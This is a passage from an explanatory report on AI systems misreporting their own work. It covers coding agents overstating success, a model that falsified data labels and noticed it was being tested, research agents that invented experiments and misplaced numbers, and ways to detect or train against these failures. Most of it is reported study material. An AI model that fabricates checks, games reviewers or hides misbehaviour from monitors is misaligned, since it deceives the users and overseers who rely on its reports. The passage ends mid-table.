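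In a second study, which used more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and an automated monitor graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. It gave a grade of 1 or 2 to 19.46% of Sol's endings and 13.62% of Astra's. These grades typically mean that the model claimed more success than it had achieved, but they also cover other misbehavior, so the share with fabricated checks was probably lower. Even so, minor misreporting may be fairly common in everyday coding work. More serious misbehavior, graded 3 or above, was rare, at 0.063% for Astra.

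Anthropic's recent results are mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was markedly more honest when working as an agent and much less likely to leave flaws in its code unreported, but this same model had fabricated a verification. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more.

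### Rewarding an honest account of the work

If training rewards good answers but doesn't penalize false reports, developers can reward the report separately. OpenAI tried this in late 2025 with a method it called *confessions*. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI asked it for a full account of whether it had followed its instructions. A grader scored this account only for honesty, and the score didn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep whatever reward the cheating earned and gain more by admitting it.

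When GPT-5 Thinking had lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in its confession, even in kinds of tests it had not been trained on. The training improved honesty only modestly, so much of the benefit may have come from asking for a confession. The method also relies on the truth being easier to produce than a convincing cover-up, and OpenAI's evidence for this was strongest for flagrant misbehavior.

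Confessions don't change the original answer. If raters still give 0.05 extra points for "I read every line", the proof-checker scores highest by writing that sentence in its review and then confessing that it's false. An editor who read the review would still be misled unless they also saw the confession. The confession would also have to come before the system deletes the model's reasoning, or the model would again have to guess what it had done.

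Researchers at Anthropic compared ways to make answers more honest, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honest behavior and adding prompts that encourage honesty worked best. The goal was a model that is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". That would help when a model knows it skipped a test, but it would help less when an agent has come to believe that a password it invented is real.

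Astra's low failure rates suggest that training can greatly reduce false reports, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI made changes at every stage, from the choice of pre-training text to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In simulated research run by Apollo Research, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned afterwards. But across Apollo's tests, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and did so in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

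Training of this kind works best where graders can check what the model did. If an agent claims to have run a test, a grader can look for the command in the log. A model that claims to have read a proof carefully leaves no such record, because the proof was in its prompt whether or not it worked through the argument. The main evidence of a careful reading is the model's written reasoning, which may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, and was less likely to reveal its own misbehavior there.

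## What happens when automated systems write whole research papers?

A research paper consists largely of reports of checks. Its authors write that they ran an experiment, measured the result and compared it with earlier work, and most readers take their word for it. A system that writes whole papers therefore has many opportunities to fabricate a check. Meta's Galactica, an early example, could not run an experiment or look up a source. Later systems write and run their own code, so they have real results, but they don't always report them correctly.

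### Galactica's three days online

Meta introduced Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, 2022, with a public demo. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) say in *Galactica* that they trained it mainly on 48 million scientific papers, along with computer code, reference works and databases of molecules and proteins. They argued that a language model could combine what many documents contain and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, whereas search engines only point to documents. According to The Conversation, Meta's press release also promoted the model's ability to explain technical papers in general language.

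Galactica had learned a lot of science for its time. When Taylor and colleagues gave it the names of well-known equations, it wrote 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. But users soon found serious faults. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited papers that did not exist. Vice reported that some of these citations named real researchers. Black wrote that Galactica's output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, said that 85% of an encyclopedia article it wrote about him was incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). When contributors to The Conversation asked about ideas from their own fields, Galactica used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, for example by confusing related algorithms.

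The critics were looking for failures and posted the ones they found, so these examples don't show how often Galactica was wrong. Black, who wrote that "grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science," was more worried about what would happen next. He expected realistic but false text to slip into real submissions, and false citations to spread from one paper to another.

Meta took the demo down on November 17. Papers with Code, the project responsible for Galactica, announced a pause and kept the models available to researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun "by casually misusing it". He also argued that the demo was not a finished product and that Galactica was a convenience, like a driving assistant in a car, not a replacement for thinking.

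That comparison is reasonable for researchers writing about their own subject, since they can notice a wrong detail much as a driver notices the car drifting. It doesn't suit people who want an unfamiliar paper explained, one of the uses Meta had advertised, because they would need to know the subject already to catch the errors. But as The Decoder pointed out, stopping work on Galactica would not solve the problem, since researchers might turn to general-purpose models that were even less accurate.

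### How Galactica cited papers and showed its work

In Galactica's training text, Taylor and colleagues put special markers around the title and first author's surname of every cited paper. Galactica therefore learned to write citations the way it wrote everything else, by predicting likely words rather than looking the paper up. They also tried using code numbers instead of titles, and found that titles gave better accuracy but made smaller models more prone to inventing papers.

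Galactica's developers tested it on 1,869 passages from real papers, each cut off just before a citation. The largest version named the paper that the author had cited in 36.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool tested. So the model had learned a good deal about which papers scientists cite and when. When it missed, it may have named a different real paper rather than inventing one. But a reader couldn't tell from the page whether a citation was right, wrong or invented.

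Taylor and colleagues also compared how often Galactica and human authors cited famous and obscure papers. Larger versions of the model matched the human pattern more closely. Galactica cited famous and obscure papers at roughly the rates scientists do, but it named the right paper only about a third of the time. The proof-checking imitator likewise matches the researcher's approval rate without distinguishing sound proofs from unsound ones.

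Galactica's reasoning had a related problem. Taylor and colleagues noted that people who write out a solution leave out the steps they do in their heads, a loss that Ruan and colleagues later measured. To make up for it, Taylor's team added about 21,500 problems with detailed working, set off by another special marker. Although these made up less than 0.01% of the training text, they raised the largest model's average score on a set of mathematics questions from 35.8% to 41.3%.

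For difficult arithmetic, the model could write a short program, then a line saying that the program had run, then its output. A real computer could have run these programs, but Taylor and colleagues left that feature off in their experiments, noting that the model could also predict the output. An answer could therefore say that a program had run when no computer had run it. The Python tests that o3 made up more than two years later had much the same form.

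The Conversation notes that published papers are biased towards certainty and positive results, so a model that copies them will tend to sound certain even when it is wrong.

### Systems that run experiments

In 2024 Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist. According to *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), the system proposes an idea, writes and runs Python programs to test it, analyzes the results and writes the paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart report in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) that Sakana promised to "automate the entire research lifecycle" for about $15 a paper.

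*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how Beel and his co-authors tested these claims. Five of the twelve experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers it completed contained wrong or hallucinated numbers. It also presented established techniques as new. Seven papers are too few for a reliable error rate, and this was an early system. But the errors show that access to real results doesn't by itself stop a model from reporting false ones.

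Later systems have had some success with human reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list two cases. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, the second version of Sakana's system, submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language processing had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

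Acceptance is weak evidence that a system does good research, Kirgis and colleagues argue. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Even the careful researcher in the proof-checking example lets through 5% of flawed proofs. If someone sent her twenty flawed ones, the chance that she would approve at least one is

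1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Automated reviewers can be far less reliable. BadScientist, a study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that automated reviewers accepted papers with no experiments behind them at rates of up to 82%.

Agents have done better on tasks where a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention tests in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. The developers of such tests don't have to trust an agent's account of its success because they measure the result themselves, just as a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. Much research has no such score, so readers have to rely on the paper.

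### Experiments that nobody ran

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) give an unusually frank account of their own system's failures. They give the system a published paper and its code, as a supervisor might give a new student. One language model lists the paper's limitations and suggests an improvement. A coding agent implements the idea and revises it until it beats the original method, for up to 50 rounds. The system then runs *ablation studies*, which change or remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Finally, a writing agent turns the code and results into a paper.

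The system produced six papers from each of three starting papers, and one researcher chose the best of each six. An automated reviewer gave the chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10. Papers from five other systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. Selection accounts for only part of this lead, since all 18 papers averaged 5.30.

Miyai and colleagues then compared the three chosen papers with the code and results. They found no citations to nonexistent papers. But at least two of the three described extra experiments that the system never ran, even though the writing agent had been instructed not to do this. The invented experiments were in the ablations and supporting analysis rather than the main results, so even a human reviewer might miss them without careful checking.

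The researchers had seen during development how this could happen. When an automated reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the draft's score rose. The agent may have been imitating human authors, who usually answer such a complaint by adding results. But human authors run the experiments first, and the writing agent had no way to run any.

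Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a detailed, well-organized record of every experiment helped more, as did having a program convert the ablation results into tables so that the agent didn't have to copy the numbers. But the final papers still contained invented experiments.

Some of the rejected drafts had higher review scores than the chosen ones, but Miyai and colleagues found more hallucinated numbers and claims in these higher-scoring drafts. A developer who kept only the drafts with the highest scores would therefore have published worse papers.

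Miyai and colleagues also submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are the main authors and reviewers. The conference rejected them, citing small improvements, few comparisons with other methods and shallow theory. The researchers accepted these criticisms but pointed out that most of the accepted papers had involved human help.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

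Not every wrong number in a paper is invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this difference using a recent test called *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents had each written follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and the test's creators had released all 135 follow-ups with the agents' files. Only 21 had passed a research integrity audit, in which GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with the agent's files.

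Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked up 256 numbers from 18 of these papers in the agents' files. Of these, 45 were not reported results, and 158 came from the experiment the paper described. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files. So 89% of the unsupported numbers were real numbers used in the wrong place, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose their sample. The table gives some examples.

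| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the older method used for comparison |
| An average error over three runs | The error from a single run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit | The 1.57 seconds that a step in the program took |

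In the proof-checking case, this would be like an imitator that had verified Lemma 4 but wrote that it had verified Lemma 7. It would have grounds for a claim, but not for the one it made. Such errors are hard to catch by searching an agent's files for each reported number, because the number is there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving the results, so even these six were not clearly made up.

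However, the study doesn't show that fabrication is rare. It left out whole numbers, so it would have missed one of the faults Astra found, a paper that reported ten runs when the agent had done nine. Astra's audit also covered statements about procedure. Papers failed 26% of the criteria on what the agent had run, and 52% of those on whether the described method matched the code. They failed only about 1% of the criteria for overt cheating, such as writing a desired result into the code. Most of these papers described work similar to what the agent had done, but got important details wrong.

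Among recent agents, Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity audit, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the papers by the other six agents passed. Because Astra was also the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, where Astra had passed 6, but it also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the most honest. OpenAI's lead therefore looks real, but the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

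### Real results, badly chosen or explained

A paper can also report every number correctly and still mislead its readers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults of this kind. They invented a task to make sure that the systems had not seen it before. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule.

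The first test was whether the systems would choose easy datasets when they had to pick four of twenty. When AI Scientist-v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory instead picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

Luo and colleagues also looked for *data leakage*, in which a system trains on the examples meant for testing it. They randomly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so a system that hadn't trained on those answers could score only about 80% or 70% on the test. Neither system trained on the test examples, but both sometimes used only part of the data or created their own dataset without mentioning this in the paper. AI Scientist-v2 reported perfect scores in three of its twenty runs. It had achieved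 those scores, but on an easier task than the one the researchers had set.

The third possible fault was reporting only the more flattering of two equally good measures of success. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. In all twenty runs where one of the measures came first, it reported only that measure.

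The most serious fault was letting test scores influence which experiment the systems wrote up. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using other data and run the final test once, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst results during development had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 never chose this candidate before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

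Jr. AI Scientist produced another example while trying to improve a method for spotting images outside a set of known categories. The usual test program processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The coding agent adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch, which indirectly indicated whether the images were familiar. This raised the method's score, but that information would not be available in real use. Miyai and colleagues write that an expert would recognize this mistake immediately. The writing agent also tended to supply plausible but groundless explanations of why a method had worked.

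In these cases the system ran an experiment and accurately reported the result, but it lacked the knowledge a good researcher would use to decide whether the result supported the conclusion. Running more code does not necessarily provide that knowledge.

### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could find these faults. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without, and inserted some of the faults by hand. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the system's logs and code. The table shows how often it was right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

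| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy or unsuitable data | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing experiments by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when given only the paper. Liu and colleagues give figures from a later version of the study, in which the extra records raised accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%.

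Even with the logs and code, the model flagged 30% of the projects without the fault, along with 78.3% of those with it. If 30% of submitted papers had a particular fault, the same share as the flawed proofs that the researcher receives, about 53% of the papers the model flagged would have it. If the model saw only the paper, the figure would be about 31%, so an editor would learn almost nothing from a flag. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research, and these results support that recommendation. But a person would still need to check the papers the model flagged.

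Logs and code also make it possible to trace individual numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that matches a number, and the words around it, with the labels in an agent's result files. It certified 85 of the 211 reported results they had traced by hand, and 78 of those 85 were correct. It was much less useful for finding errors, since most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, accepted nearly all of the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else.

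These methods depend on complete records. If an agent saved no record of a calculation, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the calculation or made the number up.

### Good engineering and rejected research

A paper can pass all of these audits and still not answer its research question. To find out whether agents can answer research questions, Kirgis and colleagues used what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS submission and asked the submission's authors to review what the agent wrote. The authors had spent months on the question, and the agent could not find their answer online.

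Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all of the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. Their main complaint was that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

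The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but dismissed those ideas after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Small experiments often miss real effects. The agents could justifiably report that they had found no effect, but they presented this as a substantive finding about the idea.

Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents did so for dozens of rounds of revision. One reviewer, a copy of the agent itself, never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This was better than inventing the missing experiments, as the Jr. AI Scientist writing agent tended to do, because it brought the paper's confidence closer to what its evidence supported. But it left the research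 question unanswered when the agents could have run better experiments. Both had spent less than half of their $3,000 by the end, and both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

Published papers seldom describe abandoned approaches or how the researchers decided to start again, so a model trained on them has few examples of such decisions to learn from. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

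Their study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, and found nearly all the same ones.

Neither test used GPT-6 Astra. *Into the Unknown* found that Astra reported its work much more accurately than the older models did, but accurate reporting was only the first of three stages in the paper's assessment. Eleven of Astra's papers passed that stage, and each failed one of the other two, which examined whether the work was complete and whether it would satisfy a scientist in the field.

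## Can readers tell warranted confidence from copied confidence?

An editor who can't follow a proof still has to decide how far to trust a review of it, and the reviewer's confidence is one of the few cues available. That cue is useful when the reviewer is human. A researcher usually knows whether she worked through an argument or only skimmed it, and she has a reason to be honest, since editors will stop believing her if proofs she vouched for keep turning out to be flawed.

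*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva et al., 2023) reviews studies in which people followed advice more willingly when the adviser expressed high confidence. Advisers built a good reputation slowly and lost it after a couple of bad suggestions. But when people had to estimate a number, even advice they considered bad shifted their answers by about 10%.

Imitation weakens both reasons for trusting a confident speaker. The imitator learned its wording from reviews by someone who had done the check, so it sounds just as confident when it is guessing. A mistake also does less harm to its reputation, because a user who opens a new conversation may not know about the errors it made with other people. But "I checked the proof" looks the same from an imitator as from an expert, and readers have learned from long experience to take such sentences seriously. Xu and colleagues found that models claimed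 more confidence in expert roles without being more accurate, and warned that this could lead to unwarranted trust.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar assessments, interests and biases, and track records. The alternative is for laypeople to judge the disputed question themselves, which a later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, also considers extremely unpromising.

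Laypeople often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, superior knowledge may be the best explanation. He considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. An imitator might also perform well because it has learned how experts respond to objections. Its arguments are still useful to a reader who can follow them.

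The *agreement of other experts* counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. More generally, let H mean that a claim is true, and let X and Y mean that a first and a second expert believe it. The second expert's agreement is worthless as extra evidence if

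P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X, not H)

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if, given the first expert's belief, the second is just as likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. Copies of one model come close to this. Suppose the imitator that can check half of the proofs approves one. The proof is then about 84% likely to be sound. A second copy can check the same half and guesses separately on the rest. If it also approves the proof, the probability rises only to about 86%, whereas the researcher's approval would raise it to about 98%.

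An imitator can easily claim credentials, as the chatbot Emilie allegedly did by giving a false license number. But it can't add a matching entry to the licensing board's records, so readers can still protect themselves by checking those records.

*Interests* are harder to judge from the text. Goldman cites a study in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model can truthfully write that no drug company pays it, but it may have learned in training to please the person asking. Goldman also warns that outsiders will struggle to notice a bias that a whole field shares, and the same applies to a bias that every copy of a model shares.

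Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have special knowledge. An imitator can borrow a person's reputation, as Grammarly's feature did, but it can't build a good record of its own just by copying an expert's style.

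Suppose the editor eventually learns whether each approved proof was sound. After ten approvals, the chance that at least one was a mistake is about 19% for the researcher, 97% for the imitator that cannot check proofs, and 39% for an imitator that can check 90% of them. The editor might therefore need many more cases to tell the last imitator from the researcher. Flaws in proofs also surface at unpredictable times, unlike errors in eclipse predictions, which show on the predicted date. By the time a flaw is found, the developer may have replaced the model.

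In another of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby describe the make and color of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses that reason after opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Readers who see only a model's finished review are like the driver with closed eyes. They need a record of what the model did to learn whether it looked at anything.

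### What models know and what readers think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's answers from its wording. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some people saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

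The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Readers never saw these probabilities. The table covers the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations. It shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing.

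| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it did not reach the reader.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. Readers who expected the models to do as well as they did on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

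In a second experiment, the other 179 people saw answers that began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to how confident the model was. Readers still gave their highest estimates to answers marked "sure" and their lowest to those marked "not sure", for all three models.

Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Readers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. Detailed expert personas tend to lengthen a model's answers, so they could increase readers' trust even when the personas add no knowledge.

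These models are now old, and newer ones write differently. But the experiment's main lesson is about readers, who had no way to tell from the text whether "I am sure" was backed by knowledge.

### What expressions of doubt can do, and what they cost

If readers follow the wording, a model could help them by expressing doubt when it has reason to. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these ratings, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations.

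However, in the multiple-choice experiments, where people chose their own answer after reading the model's, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. They could learn from a warning that an answer was doubtful, but not which answer to give instead. Outside an experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked someone who knew.

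In the second experiment, "I am not sure" appeared on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and readers could barely tell these apart. The phrase must therefore also have lowered their trust in many correct answers.

How much trust is lost depends on which reviews are hedged. Suppose the imitator that can check half of the proofs adds "I could not verify this" to half of its reviews. If it does so exactly when it is guessing, 98% of its unhedged approvals are right and 70% of the hedged ones are, so an editor knows which to send to another reviewer. If it adds the sentence at random, about 84% of both groups are right, and an editor who ignored the hedged approvals would lose half of all approvals without making the rest more reliable.

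Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated on average but does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. A quarter of its answers are wrong. Withholding the least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% also removes more than half of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, fewer than 40 would remain, about two of them wrong. This calculation did not test readers, who might give a hedged answer less weight without ignoring it. But someone who relied only on a model's most confident answers could miss many correct ones.

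### Health advice with and without reasons

Earlier evidence suggests that a model's verdict can influence people even without confident language or good reasons. Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). The participants then saw a verdict from what they believed was an AI system for detecting misinformation, and could change their rating.

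One group saw only a statement that "based on the data collected by the system", the claim was likely to be true or false. The researchers had designed the system so that half of these verdicts were wrong. A second group also got a poor explanation, which might discuss cats when the claim was about humans. A third got a plausible explanation from ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue both sides of each claim so that they could show whichever side they needed.

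More than half of people moved their rating towards the verdict even when it came without an explanation. The type of explanation made some difference, but often less than receiving a verdict did. The wording was fairly cautious (only "likely"), but it referred to data that participants could not examine.

Participants could move towards a verdict without accepting it, since someone who went from 8 to 6 still believed the claim. They didn't learn the correct answers until the end, so they had no chance to discover that the system was unreliable. The test is therefore fairly close to asking a chatbot a health question and never finding out whether it was right, but unlike long experience with one adviser.

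### When specialists judge the imitation

Specialists should be harder to mislead than the public. The sociologist Harry Collins tested this on himself after years of talking with physicists who study gravitational waves. He had the interactional expertise to discuss their work but "could not do a calculation". In 2004, Collins and Evans began testing for this kind of expertise with *imitation games*, in which judges read answers from a member of a group and from someone pretending to be one, and try to tell them apart.

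*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of whether physicists could tell a physicist's answers from those of Collins, who is not a physicist. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist each answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

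In 2015 he took a longer test, with eight new questions and more people answering. Markers scored each answer from 1 (didn't know the physics) to 4 (knew the physics), so the maximum total was 32. The table gives average scores.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
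| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists clearly distinguished Collins and their colleagues from everyone else. The two social scientists unconnected to his work gave all four groups about the same marks, and Collins concluded that the public are "very easy to fool". Two markers are too few to support that on their own. But two physicists from other specialties did little better, giving the gravitational-wave physicists an average of 22 and everyone else, including Collins, 18. Telling real expertise from its appearance seems to take knowledge of the particular field, and general scientific training may not be enough.

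One of Collins's mistakes shows how confidence can outlast the knowledge behind it. Asked why engineers might build a detector underground, he gave an explanation that had been correct ten years earlier. Physicists had since changed their view, but he had drifted away from the field and missed the change. When he marked the answers, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong.

Collins insists that the first test demonstrated real understanding and was not a hoax. This is a fair reading because he had to answer new technical questions, and the judges knew enough to recognize a bad answer. A language model that passed the same test would also deserve some credit for understanding, unless it had seen the answers before. Like Collins, it might still be unable to do the calculations.

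The test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) gives less evidence of understanding. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

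Someone guessing would pick out Dennett's answer from the model's 20% of the time. Ordinary participants did about that well, while readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, far short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

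The experts had an advantage over the usual reader of a chatbot's answer because they knew that exactly one of the five answers was real and could compare them. But they couldn't ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed the model. For this sort of reason, Schwitzgebel and colleagues say the experiment was not a *Turing test*, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine. They also warn that the model's answers did not reliably represent Dennett's views. An expert could pick an answer because it sounded like Dennett, even if he would have rejected what it said.

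Neither kind of test would show whether a reviewer had read a proof. Suppose judges received the researcher's review of a manuscript and one from the imitator, which cannot check proofs. The two verdicts would agree about 59% of the time, and the judges would then have no basis for telling which review was hers. When the verdicts differed, the judges could usually identify hers, but only by checking the proof themselves.

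## Can calibration training match stated confidence to knowledge?

Steyvers and colleagues found that models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could from the text alone. Developers can try to train a model to put that information into words. A reviewer model might then write "about 70% likely to be sound" when it is guessing, and keep "I checked the proof" for proofs it has followed. Such training usually brings a model's average confidence much closer to its accuracy. It less reliably teaches the model which of its answers are wrong, and it can't supply the result of a check the model can't do.

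### Scoring a stated probability

Most of this work relies on the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

To score the proof reviewers, we can read "sound" as a 100% chance that the proof is sound and "flawed" as a 0% chance. The researcher is wrong about 15 proofs in 1,000, so she scores 0.015. The imitator that cannot check proofs copies her verdicts and her certainty, and is wrong 41.4% of the time, so it scores 0.414. A reviewer that wrote "70% likely to be sound" about every manuscript would do much better than the imitator:

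0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

The score divides into parts that show why:

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here qₖ is one of the probabilities a reviewer states, wₖ is the share of its reviews that state it, and aₖ is the share of the proofs in those reviews that are sound. Of all the proofs, a share a = 70% are sound. The first sum measures miscalibration. It is zero if every stated probability matches the share of proofs that are sound among those given it, so that, for example, exactly 70% of the proofs given a 70% chance are sound. The second sum is *resolution*, which is high when a reviewer's confidence separates sound proofs from flawed ones. The last term is 0.21 for every reviewer because it depends only on a.

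| Reviewer | Stated chance that a proof is sound | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
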